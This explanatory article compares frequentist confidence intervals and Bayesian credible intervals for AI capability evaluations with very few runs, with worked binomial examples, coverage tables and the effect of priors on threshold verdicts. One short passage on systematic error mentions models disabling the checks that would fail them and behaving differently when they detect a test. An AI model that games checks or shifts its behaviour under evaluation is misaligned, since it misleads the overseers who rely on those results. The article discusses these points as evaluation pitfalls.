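# Bayesian posteriors and frequentist intervals in AI capability evaluations with few data

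## What does an evaluation with few runs estimate, and what do the two intervals claim?

A capability evaluation tests how well an AI model performs certain tasks, such as repairing a program, breaking into a practice computer network or answering graduate-level biology questions. Developers of the most capable models use these tests to compare systems, and some of their safety policies tie extra safeguards to the results. The raw result is often just a count of successes in a number of attempts. Chance affects the count, so careful evaluators attach a range to it, and there are two main ways to compute one. Frequentist statistics, which treats probability as a frequency over many repetitions, produces confidence intervals. Bayesian statistics, which also uses probability to describe uncertainty about a single unknown quantity, produces credible intervals, and these require the evaluator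 to state what she assumed before seeing the count. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes both as appropriate ways to report uncertainty. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union. The choice between the two intervals seldom matters much with thousands of attempts, but it can with ten.

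### Why the counts are small

A run is one attempt by a model at a task, and runs on long tasks are expensive. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 computer tasks. At list prices, with no discount for text that the model rereads, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $397 per task, or about $30,581 for one pass through the suite. Ten passes would cost about $306,000. The cheapest model, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, cost only about $285 per pass, but it was far weaker, and safety questions tend to concern the strongest model. Costs like these explain why many current benchmarks run each model only once per task. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), for example, has one run per task for each of its 12 models on 48 computer science research tasks. Reported costs for the long, real-world trials in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier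 AI Capabilities* (2026) range from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars.

Writing the tasks costs money too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite a collection of 510 legal contracts that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million. They also cite FrontierMath, for which more than 60 mathematicians wrote around 300 problems; some of its 23 categories had fewer than three problems. A human uplift study compares people who have a model's help with people who have, for example, only internet search, so researchers must recruit and supervise a person for each data point.

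### From ten runs to a success rate

Suppose a developer runs a model ten times on one task, which is to take over a practice network without help. The developer's safety policy calls for action if the model's success rate, θ, reaches a threshold of 20%. Here θ is the share of runs that would succeed in the long run under the same conditions. Two possible results of the ten runs are no successes and three successes.

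The observed fractions, 0% and 30%, are only estimates of θ, because the same model can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists several causes, including random word choice in the model's output, small hardware irregularities and randomness in the test environment. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the effect by running twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. The gap between a configuration's best and worst passes through the tasks ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness from word choice, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the pass. In the experiments of *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine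 attempts was noise between repeated runs.

Those swings occurred in averages over hundreds of tasks. Ten runs leave far more to chance. If the runs are independent and share the same θ, the probability of k successes is

P(k | θ) = C(10, k) · θ^k · (1 − θ)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten runs succeed. For the two results in the example this gives:

| Success rate θ | Probability of 0 in 10 | Probability of 3 in 10 |
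|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.599 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.057 |
| 20% | 0.107 | 0.201 |
| 30% | 0.028 | 0.267 |
| 40% | 0.006 | 0.215 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.117 |

A model whose true success rate is exactly at the 20% threshold fails all ten runs about one time in nine. A model with a true rate of 10% succeeds in three or more of the ten runs about 7% of the time. So neither zero nor three successes in ten runs is enough to tell whether a model's true rate is above or below 20%.

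Each column of the table, with the count fixed and θ varying, is a likelihood, which measures how well each value of θ accounts for the result. A likelihood is not yet a probability distribution over θ, so the values in a column need not add up to 1. Bayesians and frequentists both use the likelihood but differ in what they do with it.

### The Bayesian statement

Thomas Bayes, in *An Essay Towards Solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, posed almost exactly the developer's question in 1763: given how often an event has happened and failed, what is the chance that its probability lies between two named limits? An answer needs one more ingredient, a prior, which is a probability distribution over θ that states what the evaluator assumes before counting the runs. Bayes' rule combines the prior p(θ) with the likelihood:

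p(θ | k) = P(k | θ) · p(θ) / ∫₀¹ P(k | t) · p(t) dt

The left side is the posterior, the distribution over θ after the runs. The integral on the right adds up likelihood times prior over every possible rate t, so that the posterior probabilities total 1.

In a toy case, θ is either 5% or 30%, and each has a prior probability of one half. After ten runs with no successes, the likelihoods from the table are 0.599 for 5% and 0.028 for 30%. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior probability that θ is 30% is 0.028 / (0.599 + 0.028), or about 4.5%. After three successes in ten runs, it is 0.267 / (0.010 + 0.267), or about 96%. A real analysis follows the same steps but spreads the prior over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the posterior is a curve instead of two numbers.

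A 95% credible interval is a range of θ that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Many ranges meet this definition, and a common convention is to use the one with 2.5% of the probability below it and 2.5% above. The developer can also calculate the posterior probability that θ is above 20% directly, without an interval.

### The frequentist statement

Jerzy Neyman introduced the confidence interval in the 1930s to avoid needing a prior. In his theory, θ is fixed but unknown, and probabilities apply only to the data and to quantities computed from them.

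Ten runs can produce eleven success counts, from 0 to 10, so a confidence procedure for this experiment is a list of eleven intervals, one per count, which the evaluator could write down before the first run. The procedure's coverage at a given true success rate θ is the total probability, under that θ, of the counts whose intervals contain it. If the intervals containing 20% are those for counts 0 to 4, coverage at θ = 20% is 96.7%. This means that if the ten-run experiment were repeated many times with a model whose true rate is 20%, about 96.7% of the resulting intervals would contain that rate. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) follows Neyman in defining a 95% confidence interval as one produced by a procedure with 95% coverage at every possible θ. Because counts are whole numbers, actual procedures only approximate this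 with ten runs.

Now let the model succeed three times, and let the report give a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 60%. Common frequentist methods yield about that range for three in ten, and so does a Bayesian analysis whose prior treats all rates as equally probable. The numbers agree, but they support different sentences:

- As a confidence interval: a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments produced the range 11% to 60% this time.
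- As a credible interval: given this prior, this model of the data and these ten runs, the probability that θ lies between 11% and 60% is 95%.

People very often read a confidence interval's coverage as the probability that the one interval they computed contains the true value. Morey and his co-authors call this the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" and illustrate it with a deliberately silly procedure. It takes two measurements of a continuous quantity and reports the whole number line as the interval if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. Before the data arrive, the procedure has a 50% chance of capturing the true mean, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure. Afterward, nobody should be 50% sure that the reported interval contains the mean, since the whole line certainly does and the empty interval certainly does not. Sensible procedures are nothing like this bad, but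 their coverage also describes the intervals that could come out before the runs, and does not by itself attach a probability to the one that did. Neyman considered whether one could say, after drawing the sample, that the true value lies in the computed interval with the stated probability, and wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative."

Training does not reliably prevent people from misreading confidence intervals. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 12 studies of how more than 5,700 students, researchers and clinicians interpret these intervals, and found misreadings across disciplines and career stages. In the best known of these studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about an interval. All six were false according to the study's answer key,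 but only about 2% of participants rejected them all. Later researchers criticised the questionnaire's methodology, so the 2% figure is probably unreliable, although surveys elsewhere found similar difficulties.

Most readers want the Bayesian claim, that the interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that this claim requires a prior as well as all the assumptions behind a confidence interval. A Bayesian interval also does not automatically guarantee coverage at a fixed θ, but statisticians can measure its coverage by simulation, as Bowyer and colleagues did.

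### The rate on which tasks?

Both intervals are ranges for θ, so neither means anything until θ is exactly defined. θ is the estimand, the quantity the study sets out to estimate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), distinguishes two estimands that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of tasks in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential tasks similar to those in the test.

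Suppose the developer in the running example instead gives the model ten different tasks, once each, and it solves three. With only one run per task, the developer can't tell which of two extreme cases produced this result. In the first, the model always solves those three tasks and never the other seven. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 30%, and every repeat of the test would give 3 out of 10. Its generalized accuracy remains quite uncertain, because another ten tasks from the same class might include one that it can solve, or six. In the second, the model has a 30% chance of solving each task in the class, so the two accuracies are equal and all the uncertainty comes from chance within runs.

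The general rule is short. With n tasks drawn at random from the class and m independent runs of each, let W be the average variance of a single run's outcome within a task, and B the variance of success rates between tasks. The variance of the observed average is

- W / (n·m) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy, and
- B / n + W / (n·m) as an estimate of generalized accuracy.

Running each task more times shrinks only the term with W. In the first extreme case, going from one run per task to ten leaves the standard error (the square root of the variance) of generalized accuracy at about 14 percentage points. In the second case, it falls from about 14 to under 5 percentage points.

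Real agents lie between these extremes. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. The three figures would have been equal if the agent had always solved some tasks and never solved the rest. With the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved about 88% at least once and about 0.5% all five times.

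The choice of estimand can change a conclusion. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of tasks, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is usually the relevant quantity for a danger threshold, since a safety policy covers more than one practice network. Ten runs on a single task, as in the original example, contain no information about B. An interval computed from them applies only to that task, and extending it to network attacks in general requires an argument from outside the data.

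### What neither interval covers

The only error discussed so far is sampling error, which makes the estimate miss the estimand because the evaluator saw only some of the possible runs or tasks. It shrinks as the evaluator adds runs or tasks, whichever were too few. Systematic error comes from a fault in the test that pushes results in one direction, however many runs there are. Confidence and credible intervals, as evaluators usually compute them, don't account for systematic error.

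When a model appears safe, the main worry is weak elicitation, meaning that evaluators did too little to draw out what it can do through better prompts, tools or larger budgets. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. The Last Ones, one of AISI's practice networks, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A developer who capped runs below that would presumably have recorded 0 successes in 10 runs, and still 0 in 100. Time limits can hide capability too. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 42% of all solutions came after the first hour.

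Other faults inflate the score. A model's training data may have included the test questions (contamination), or the model may take a shortcut, such as looking up the answer online or disabling the checks that would have failed it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns about both. It also warns about models that behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, which could raise or lower the score.

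The test may also measure the wrong thing. Success on a practice network with nobody defending it might show that a model can chain together known exploits, without showing that it could do so against a company whose staff are watching. Researchers call this a question of construct validity, and because it concerns the task itself, no number of successes can answer it.

Suppose the model in the example would succeed in 30% of runs with a generous budget but only 5% with a tight one. Ten runs with the tight budget would most likely produce no successes. If the developer decided ten runs were too few and did a thousand with the same budget, about 50 would succeed, and either kind of interval would extend from roughly 4% to 6%, far below the 20% threshold.

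## Which intervals can be trusted with few runs?

Suppose the practice network is a fair test, the token budget is generous, and the developer's ten runs are independent attempts at the same task. Chance is then the only source of error, and an interval should measure it correctly. Evaluators can choose from half a dozen methods, which give nearly the same interval when there are thousands of runs. With ten runs and no successes, however, the upper limit for θ ranges from 0% to 31% depending on the method.

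### The standard-error interval and the bootstrap

When language-model evaluations include error bars at all, Bowyer and colleagues observe, the bars usually come from a standard error. The field's main guide to this practice comes from Anthropic, where Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out formulas for single scores, for groups of related questions and for comparisons between models. For k successes in n runs, let p be the observed fraction k/n. Then

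SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

95% interval = p ± 1.96 · SE

The central limit theorem justifies the second line. The average of many independent scores has an approximately normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and a normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For a success rate, statisticians call this interval the Wald or normal-approximation interval.

Three successes in ten give a standard error of 14.5 percentage points and an interval from 1.6% to 58.4%, which looks reasonable. One success in ten gives an interval from −8.6% to 28.6%, although a rate cannot be negative. Zero successes in ten give a standard error of √(0 · 1 / 10) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which taken literally would mean that the model can never succeed.

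Miller says the central limit theorem applies when an evaluation has a large number of questions, and the smallest benchmark in his examples has 164. Evaluators go wrong when they apply his method to ten runs, where there is little justification for the approximation.

The bootstrap doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it can also produce an interval of zero width. The evaluator draws ten outcomes from the ten observed ones, with replacement, so some outcomes can appear more than once and others not at all. She records the success fraction, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the fractions. With three successes in ten, the interval runs from 0% to 60%. With none, the interval has zero width, because she has only failures to draw from and every resample has a success fraction of 0%.

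### Four intervals that survive a zero

Clopper and Pearson published an interval in 1934 that uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. For 0 in 10 the upper limit solves

(1 − θ)^10 = 0.025, so θ = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) = 30.8%

and the lower limit is 0%. For three successes the interval runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. Its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate, however few the runs. Because counts are whole numbers, coverage is usually well above 95%, and the intervals are correspondingly wide.

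Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but repairs its weakest step. The ordinary formula computes the standard error from the observed fraction, which is why a fraction of zero gives an error of zero. Wilson instead asks, for each candidate rate θ, whether the observed fraction lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, and computes the standard error from θ itself:

(p − θ)² ≤ z² · θ(1 − θ) / n, with z = 1.96

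Solving this quadratic inequality for θ gives the limits

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

When p = 0, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For ten runs that is 3.84/13.84, or 27.8%.

A Bayesian evaluator needs a prior, and the convenient family for success rates is the Beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) density is proportional to θ^(a−1) · (1 − θ)^(b−1). The likelihood of k successes in n runs is proportional to θ^k · (1 − θ)^(n−k). Multiplying them only adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution:

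Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

The prior therefore acts like pseudo-runs, with *a* imagined successes and *b* imagined failures added to the real runs. The uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally probable, is Beta(1, 1), or one pseudo-run of each kind. The Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½), or half a pseudo-run of each kind. It puts more probability near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does, and Harold Jeffreys designed it so that conclusions would not depend on whether the analyst works with the rate, its logarithm or some other scale. The credible intervals here are equal-tailed, with 2.5% of the posterior beyond each end. For 0 successes in 10 runs, the uniform prior gives a posterior of Beta(1, 11), whose upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/11), or 28.5%.

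| Method | 0 successes in 10 | 3 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 1.6% to 58.4% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 60% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 30.8% | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| Wilson | 0% to 27.8% | 10.8% to 60.3% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.23% to 28.5% | 10.9% to 61.0% |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 0.005% to 21.7% | 9.3% to 60.6% |

All the intervals from the last four methods contain the 20% threshold, so they leave the developer's question open for either result.

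Clopper-Pearson limits also have a Bayesian reading. The upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k), the posterior of an evaluator who adds one imagined success and no failure. The lower limit comes from adding one imagined failure and no success. The interval is wider than the one from a uniform prior because each limit includes only the imagined run that pushes it outward, while the uniform prior adds both runs to both limits.

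### How many clean runs would be enough?

A developer who wants to clear a model cares only about the upper limit, so a one-sided statement fits the purpose better: with 95% confidence, θ is below some value. The whole 5% allowance for error then goes to the upper end. After n runs without a success, the limit solves (1 − θ)^n = 0.05. For small θ the left side is close to e^(−nθ), and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, so

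upper limit ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n runs with no failures. For ten such runs it gives 30%, while the exact one-sided limit is 25.9%. The approximation improves as n grows.

The same equation can be solved for the number of runs a developer needs to rule out a given success rate. Fourteen runs without a success rule out a rate of 20% or higher with one-sided 95% confidence, and 299 rule out 1% or higher. With two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals, the numbers rise to 17 and 368. GPT-6 Astra's average list-price cost on the long terminal tasks described earlier was about $397 a run, so 14 runs would cost about $5,600 and 299 about $119,000.

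These numbers assume that every run fails. If one succeeds, the developer needs 22 runs instead of 14 to rule out 20%, and 473 instead of 299 to rule out 1%. She must also fix the number of runs beforehand, because adding runs until the interval looks good changes the coverage. Even a model well below the threshold can succeed at least once. If its true success rate is 5%, it has only a 49% chance of failing all 14 runs.

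### A simulation, and what it could have found

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated evaluations, where the true rate θ is known. They drew 100 values of θ uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each value, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They measured the coverage of each type of interval and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

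Normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals contained the true success rate less often than intended. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the intended coverage at all four sample sizes, and Clopper-Pearson exceeded it. The researchers recommend Wilson's interval or the Bayesian interval for a single success rate.

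The simulation's design guaranteed that the Bayesian interval would have 95% coverage on average, because the simulation drew the true rates from a uniform distribution and the Bayesian analysis assumed a uniform prior. For example, by Bayes' rule, the true rates behind all the simulated ten-question datasets with three successes follow the posterior for three successes, and the interval holds 95% of that posterior by definition. The same applies to every other count, so only simulation noise can move the average coverage away from 95%. This result therefore confirms that the code works, but it gives no independent evidence that the interval suits real models.

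Wilson's interval had no such guarantee, so its good performance is more informative. The normal interval's failure is also real, and arithmetic explains part of it. When true rates are uniformly distributed, all eleven possible counts on a ten-question test, from 0 to 10, are equally likely. The normal interval has zero width at 0 and 10, so it misses the true rate in at least two of the eleven cases, and its average coverage cannot exceed 9/11, or about 82%.

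Bowyer and colleagues also tested the intervals on simulated data whose true rates did not come from the prior used in the analysis. In one set of checks, they drew the true rates from three narrower distributions, centred on 50%, about 83% and about 17%, but kept a uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide with few questions, though this problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. In another set, they fixed the true rate θ at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulated 3,000 datasets for each, with much the same pattern of results. These checks make the recommendation more credible, but none used a fixed rate less than 5 percentage points from 0% or 100%. Dangerous capabilities are often rare at first, so developers need to know how the intervals perform closer to zero.

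### Average coverage and worst-case coverage

For ten runs nobody needs a simulation, since there are only eleven possible counts. Adding up their probabilities gives the following exact coverage for intervals with a nominal 95%:

| Method | θ = 0.1% | θ = 1% | θ = 5% | θ = 20% | θ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
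| Wilson | 99.0% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Uniform prior | 0% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Jeffreys prior | 99.0% | 90.4% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

The zero in the row for the uniform prior is correct. The equal-tailed interval always leaves 2.5% of the posterior below its lower end, so it starts at 0.23% after ten failures and higher after one or more successes. An interval from ten runs therefore never contains a true rate of 0.1%. Average coverage barely reflects this, because rates below 0.23% make up only 0.23% of a uniform distribution.

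Such a failure is harmless when the question is whether the success rate exceeds 20%, because the interval lies only slightly above a tiny true rate. But it would mislead a reader who took the lower limit of 0.23% as evidence that the model sometimes succeeds. The model never succeeded in these runs, and the limit comes entirely from the prior and the convention of cutting equal tails.

Coverage also jumps as θ changes, because a small shift can move θ out of the interval for one of the counts. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) describe the coverage of the normal interval as "chaotic" and warn against the textbook rules about when it is safe. For small n they recommend Wilson's interval or the equal-tailed Jeffreys interval. In a follow-up, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002), they find that the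 normal interval, despite its poorer coverage, is longer on average than Wilson's or Jeffreys', except for rates near 0 or 1.

Wilson's interval also has low coverage at some true rates. With ten runs, the interval for one success starts at 1.8%. If the true rate is 1.7%, only the interval for zero successes contains it, and coverage falls to 84%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, adopts Wilson's interval on the grounds that its coverage is near-nominal with as few as three runs. That is fair for most true rates, but at a true rate of 6% the exact coverage with three runs is 83%.

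When a developer wants to clear a model, the error to worry about is an upper limit below the true rate. With a two-sided 95% interval, this should happen at most 2.5% of the time. If the true rate θ is just above the upper limit that a method reports for 0 successes in 10 runs, the probability that all ten runs fail, making the limit too low, is 2.5% for Clopper-Pearson, 3.5% for the uniform prior, 3.9% for Wilson and 8.6% for Jeffreys. The Jeffreys interval has good average coverage, but its upper limit would fall below a true rate of 22% in about one in twelve ten-run evaluations. The Clopper-Pearson interval is wider, but it guarantees that this error happens at most 2.5% of the time, which is useful when missing a danger would have serious consequences.

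### One-sided and highest-density intervals

One simple way to repair the uniform-prior interval after ten failures in ten runs is to report a one-sided limit. The interval then runs from 0% to the 95th percentile of the posterior, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or 23.8%, so it contains 0.1%. The corresponding Clopper-Pearson limit is 25.9%, and the Jeffreys limit is 17.1%. Only the Jeffreys limit is below the 20% threshold, so the choice between two priors meant to be neutral can determine whether the model passes. With three successes in ten runs, a developer might instead want one-sided lower limits. These are 8.7% for Clopper-Pearson and 13.5% for the uniform prior, and neither is high enough to show that the model is above the threshold.

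The other repair is the highest-density interval, the shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior. After 0 in 10, the uniform-prior posterior is highest at zero and falls steadily, so this interval also runs from 0% to 23.8%. After three successes, both limits lie strictly between 0% and 100%. An evaluator can therefore adopt this rule in advance and apply it to every count. However, the interval depends on the scale used to compute it. If she computes it for the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and converts the limits back to a success rate, the interval excludes zero again.

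Either repair lowers the upper limit from 28.5% to 23.8%, because the interval now excludes 5% of the posterior probability at the top instead of 2.5% at each end. An evaluator who switches to the one-sided version after seeing ten failures gets a more reassuring limit from the same runs, so evaluators should choose the type of interval before the first run.

### The simulations behind evalstats

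*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) reports a larger comparison. It introduces evalstats, a Python package that selects statistical methods automatically, and presents the simulations on which those selections are based. The simulations for pass-or-fail data used twelve fixed true rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. Because the rates were fixed and leaned towards the extremes, no method could benefit from a prior that matched the distribution of true rates.

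Each interval in the simulations also gets an interval score, which is its width plus a penalty if it misses the true rate. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the interval to the true rate. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any setting | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 0.239 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.244 |
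| Uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 0.245 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.248 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 0.436 |
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.441 |

Jeffreys and Wilson score best, and Arawjo chose Wilson as the package's default to keep its methods frequentist. The first four methods differ little, but the last two score far worse. The order was similar on samples from real benchmark results, where the normal interval did less badly, with 90.6% average coverage. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

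The figures in the lowest-coverage column depend on which true rates the simulation included, so they deserve some caution. The uniform prior's 81.0% probably comes from ten runs at a true rate of 2%, where the exact figure is 81.7%. Its interval for one success starts at 2.3% and misses that rate, while Wilson's starts at 1.8% and contains it. If the simulation had included a rate of 1.7%, coverage for both methods would have fallen to about 84% there. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) puts Wilson's lowest coverage at 89%, with 11 observations and a rate of 95%, but that is also only the lowest among the combinations tested. The same study favors the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds about two successes and two failures before applying the normal formula, and found that its coverage never dropped below 92.5%.

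The developer in the running example would get no interval from evalstats, which reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo describes the cutoff as loosely informed by the simulations. At about that size, it becomes hardest to control false positives in comparisons without losing the power to detect real differences. The rule is sensible for a general-purpose tool, since users may also run comparisons and correct for errors by automated judges. But it isn't a mathematical limit on estimating a single success rate, because the guaranteed coverage of Clopper-Pearson intervals still holds with ten runs, or even three. Reporting only "0 out of 10" would leave readers to guess at the uncertainty.

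### Runs that belong together

So far the runs have been independent attempts at one task. Suppose instead that the developer makes five runs on each of two practice networks, and the model succeeds three times on one and never on the other. The total is still 3 in 10, but the split suggests that success depends heavily on the network. Because they cover only two networks, these ten runs provide much less evidence about how the model would do on other networks than ten independent runs would.

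Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data. The squared clustered standard error is the ordinary squared standard error plus a correction for runs in the same group. To compute the correction, the deviations of two runs from the overall average are multiplied together for every ordered pair of different runs in the same group, and the sum of these products is divided by n². In the example, the correction raises the squared standard error from 0.021 to 0.045, and the standard error from 14.5 to 21.2 percentage points. The correction can also matter on large benchmarks. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one.

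With few groups, the normal approximation is unreliable even after the correction. The example's interval now runs from −12% to 72%, and it depends on an estimate of the variation between networks based on only two of them. If every run fails, all the deviations are zero and the interval still has zero width.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on ordinary and clustered standard errors both failed to achieve the right coverage on small grouped datasets. The researchers knew of no ready-made frequentist alternative for such data. They instead use a simple Bayesian hierarchical model, which gives each group its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around an overall θ, and infers the spread between groups from the data. They compute the posterior by importance sampling. They draw 10,000 candidate pairs of θ and spread from the prior, weight each pair by how well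 it accounts for the observed counts, and resample the pairs in proportion to their weights. This took at most a fifth of a second on an ordinary processor.

Only this method had the right coverage at all sizes, but the simulated data came from the model it assumes, so average coverage was again guaranteed. Coverage stayed close to ideal when the researchers changed the distribution of θ or fixed its value. In the fixed-rate checks, though, they still drew the spread between groups from the assumed distribution. With two or three groups, the data contain little information about that spread, so the prior largely determines the estimate. The evidence shows that evaluators must model the grouping, but not how well this model performs when real tasks vary more or less than it assumes.

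### Comparing two models

Posteriors make comparisons between models easy to state. Suppose one model succeeds in three of ten runs and another in none, with separate runs for each. Under independent uniform priors, the probability that the first model has the higher success rate is 95.5%. An evaluator can estimate this by drawing many pairs of rates from the two posteriors and counting how often the first exceeds the second, as Bowyer and colleagues recommend. A frequentist test of the same difference, Fisher's exact test, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.105, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

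The two answers differ for much the same reason that Clopper-Pearson intervals are wide. Patricia Altham showed in 1969 that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors. If the evaluator adds one imagined failure to the better model's results and one imagined success to the worse model's, the posterior probability that the ranking is wrong is exactly 0.105. Fisher's test protects against false positives whatever the two true rates are, and with ten runs this protection leaves it a low chance of detecting a real difference.

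If both models attempt the same tasks, a paired analysis can reduce noise by comparing results task by task, which removes the effect of some tasks being hard for both models. Miller computes the standard error from the per-task differences, which helps whenever the two models tend to succeed on the same tasks. But when the models' results differ on only a few tasks, the normal approximation also fails here. Bowyer and colleagues therefore built a Bayesian model with two success rates and a correlation between them, using a prior that favours positive correlations. In their paired test, all the non-Bayesian methods had coverage well below target on small datasets.

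Their list of competing methods left out a good frequentist interval for paired differences, a corrected version of the normal formula that Bonett and Price published in 2012. Arawjo tested it against the Bayesian paired method on simulated data. The Bonett-Price interval covered the true difference 97.9% of the time on average, with a low of 91.7%. The Bayesian method averaged 97.4%, with a low of 89.0%. The frequentist calculation was also about 80 times faster, though both take only milliseconds. So ready-made frequentist tools are lacking for grouped runs, but not for paired ones.

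Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian paired method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. In the accompanying tests, what appears to be the same method had a false-positive rate of 2.1% with 20 items and 9.4% with 100, against a target of 5%. More data should improve a correct Bayesian analysis, so the problem is probably in the computation. With many items, the posterior occupies a tiny part of the prior's range, and few of the 10,000 draws land there. If that is the cause, more draws or a better sampling algorithm would fix it without changing the underlying model. An evaluator who uses the published code on a larger benchmark should still check for the problem.

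### When the posterior mean adds nothing

Many evaluators only want to rank models. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian replacement for pass@k, a common measure that estimates the probability of at least one correct answer in k attempts. They give each question its own uniform prior, compute the posterior mean of each success rate, and average the means over all questions. If a model makes N attempts at every question and A is its plain average accuracy, the result is

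(N · A + 1) / (N + 2)

When all models have the same number of attempts, the Bayesian score is an increasing linear function of plain accuracy, A, so it ranks the models exactly as plain accuracy does, as Hariri and colleagues prove. In their tests with eleven models, the Bayesian ranking on one set of competition mathematics problems settled after about 27 attempts per question on average, compared with about 49 for pass@k. Plain accuracy would have settled just as fast, so the gain came from giving up pass@k. The Bayesian calculation adds a measure of uncertainty that doesn't collapse to zero.

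The same formula shows why a prior that is harmless for ranking models can be bad for comparing one with a threshold. Suppose a model tries ten different tasks once each and fails them all. With N = 1 and A = 0, the formula puts its average success rate at 33%, with a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. That estimate would place the model above the 20% threshold. A single uniform prior on a success rate shared by all ten tasks would have given 8.3%. The estimate is so high because separate uniform priors add ten imagined successes and ten imagined failures to only ten real runs, and together they encode a firm belief that the average is near 50%. In a ranking, they shift every model's estimate in the same way, so the order doesn't change.

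## How far can the choice of prior change a verdict?

With only ten real runs on a task, the imagined runs in a Beta prior can determine whether a model passes. Suppose three evaluators assess the same ten runs on the practice network. The first has watched earlier models fail on similar networks and uses Beta(1, 9), which represents one imagined success and nine imagined failures. The second uses the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). The third knows that the model has solved harder tasks and uses Beta(3, 1).

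Adding ten real failures gives the posteriors Beta(1, 19), Beta(1, 11) and Beta(3, 11). The mean of a posterior is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

which is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed fraction. The prior's weight is (a + b)/(a + b + n). For Beta(1, 9), ten pseudo-runs face ten real runs, so the prior supplies half of the estimate. After 100 real runs it supplies one eleventh.

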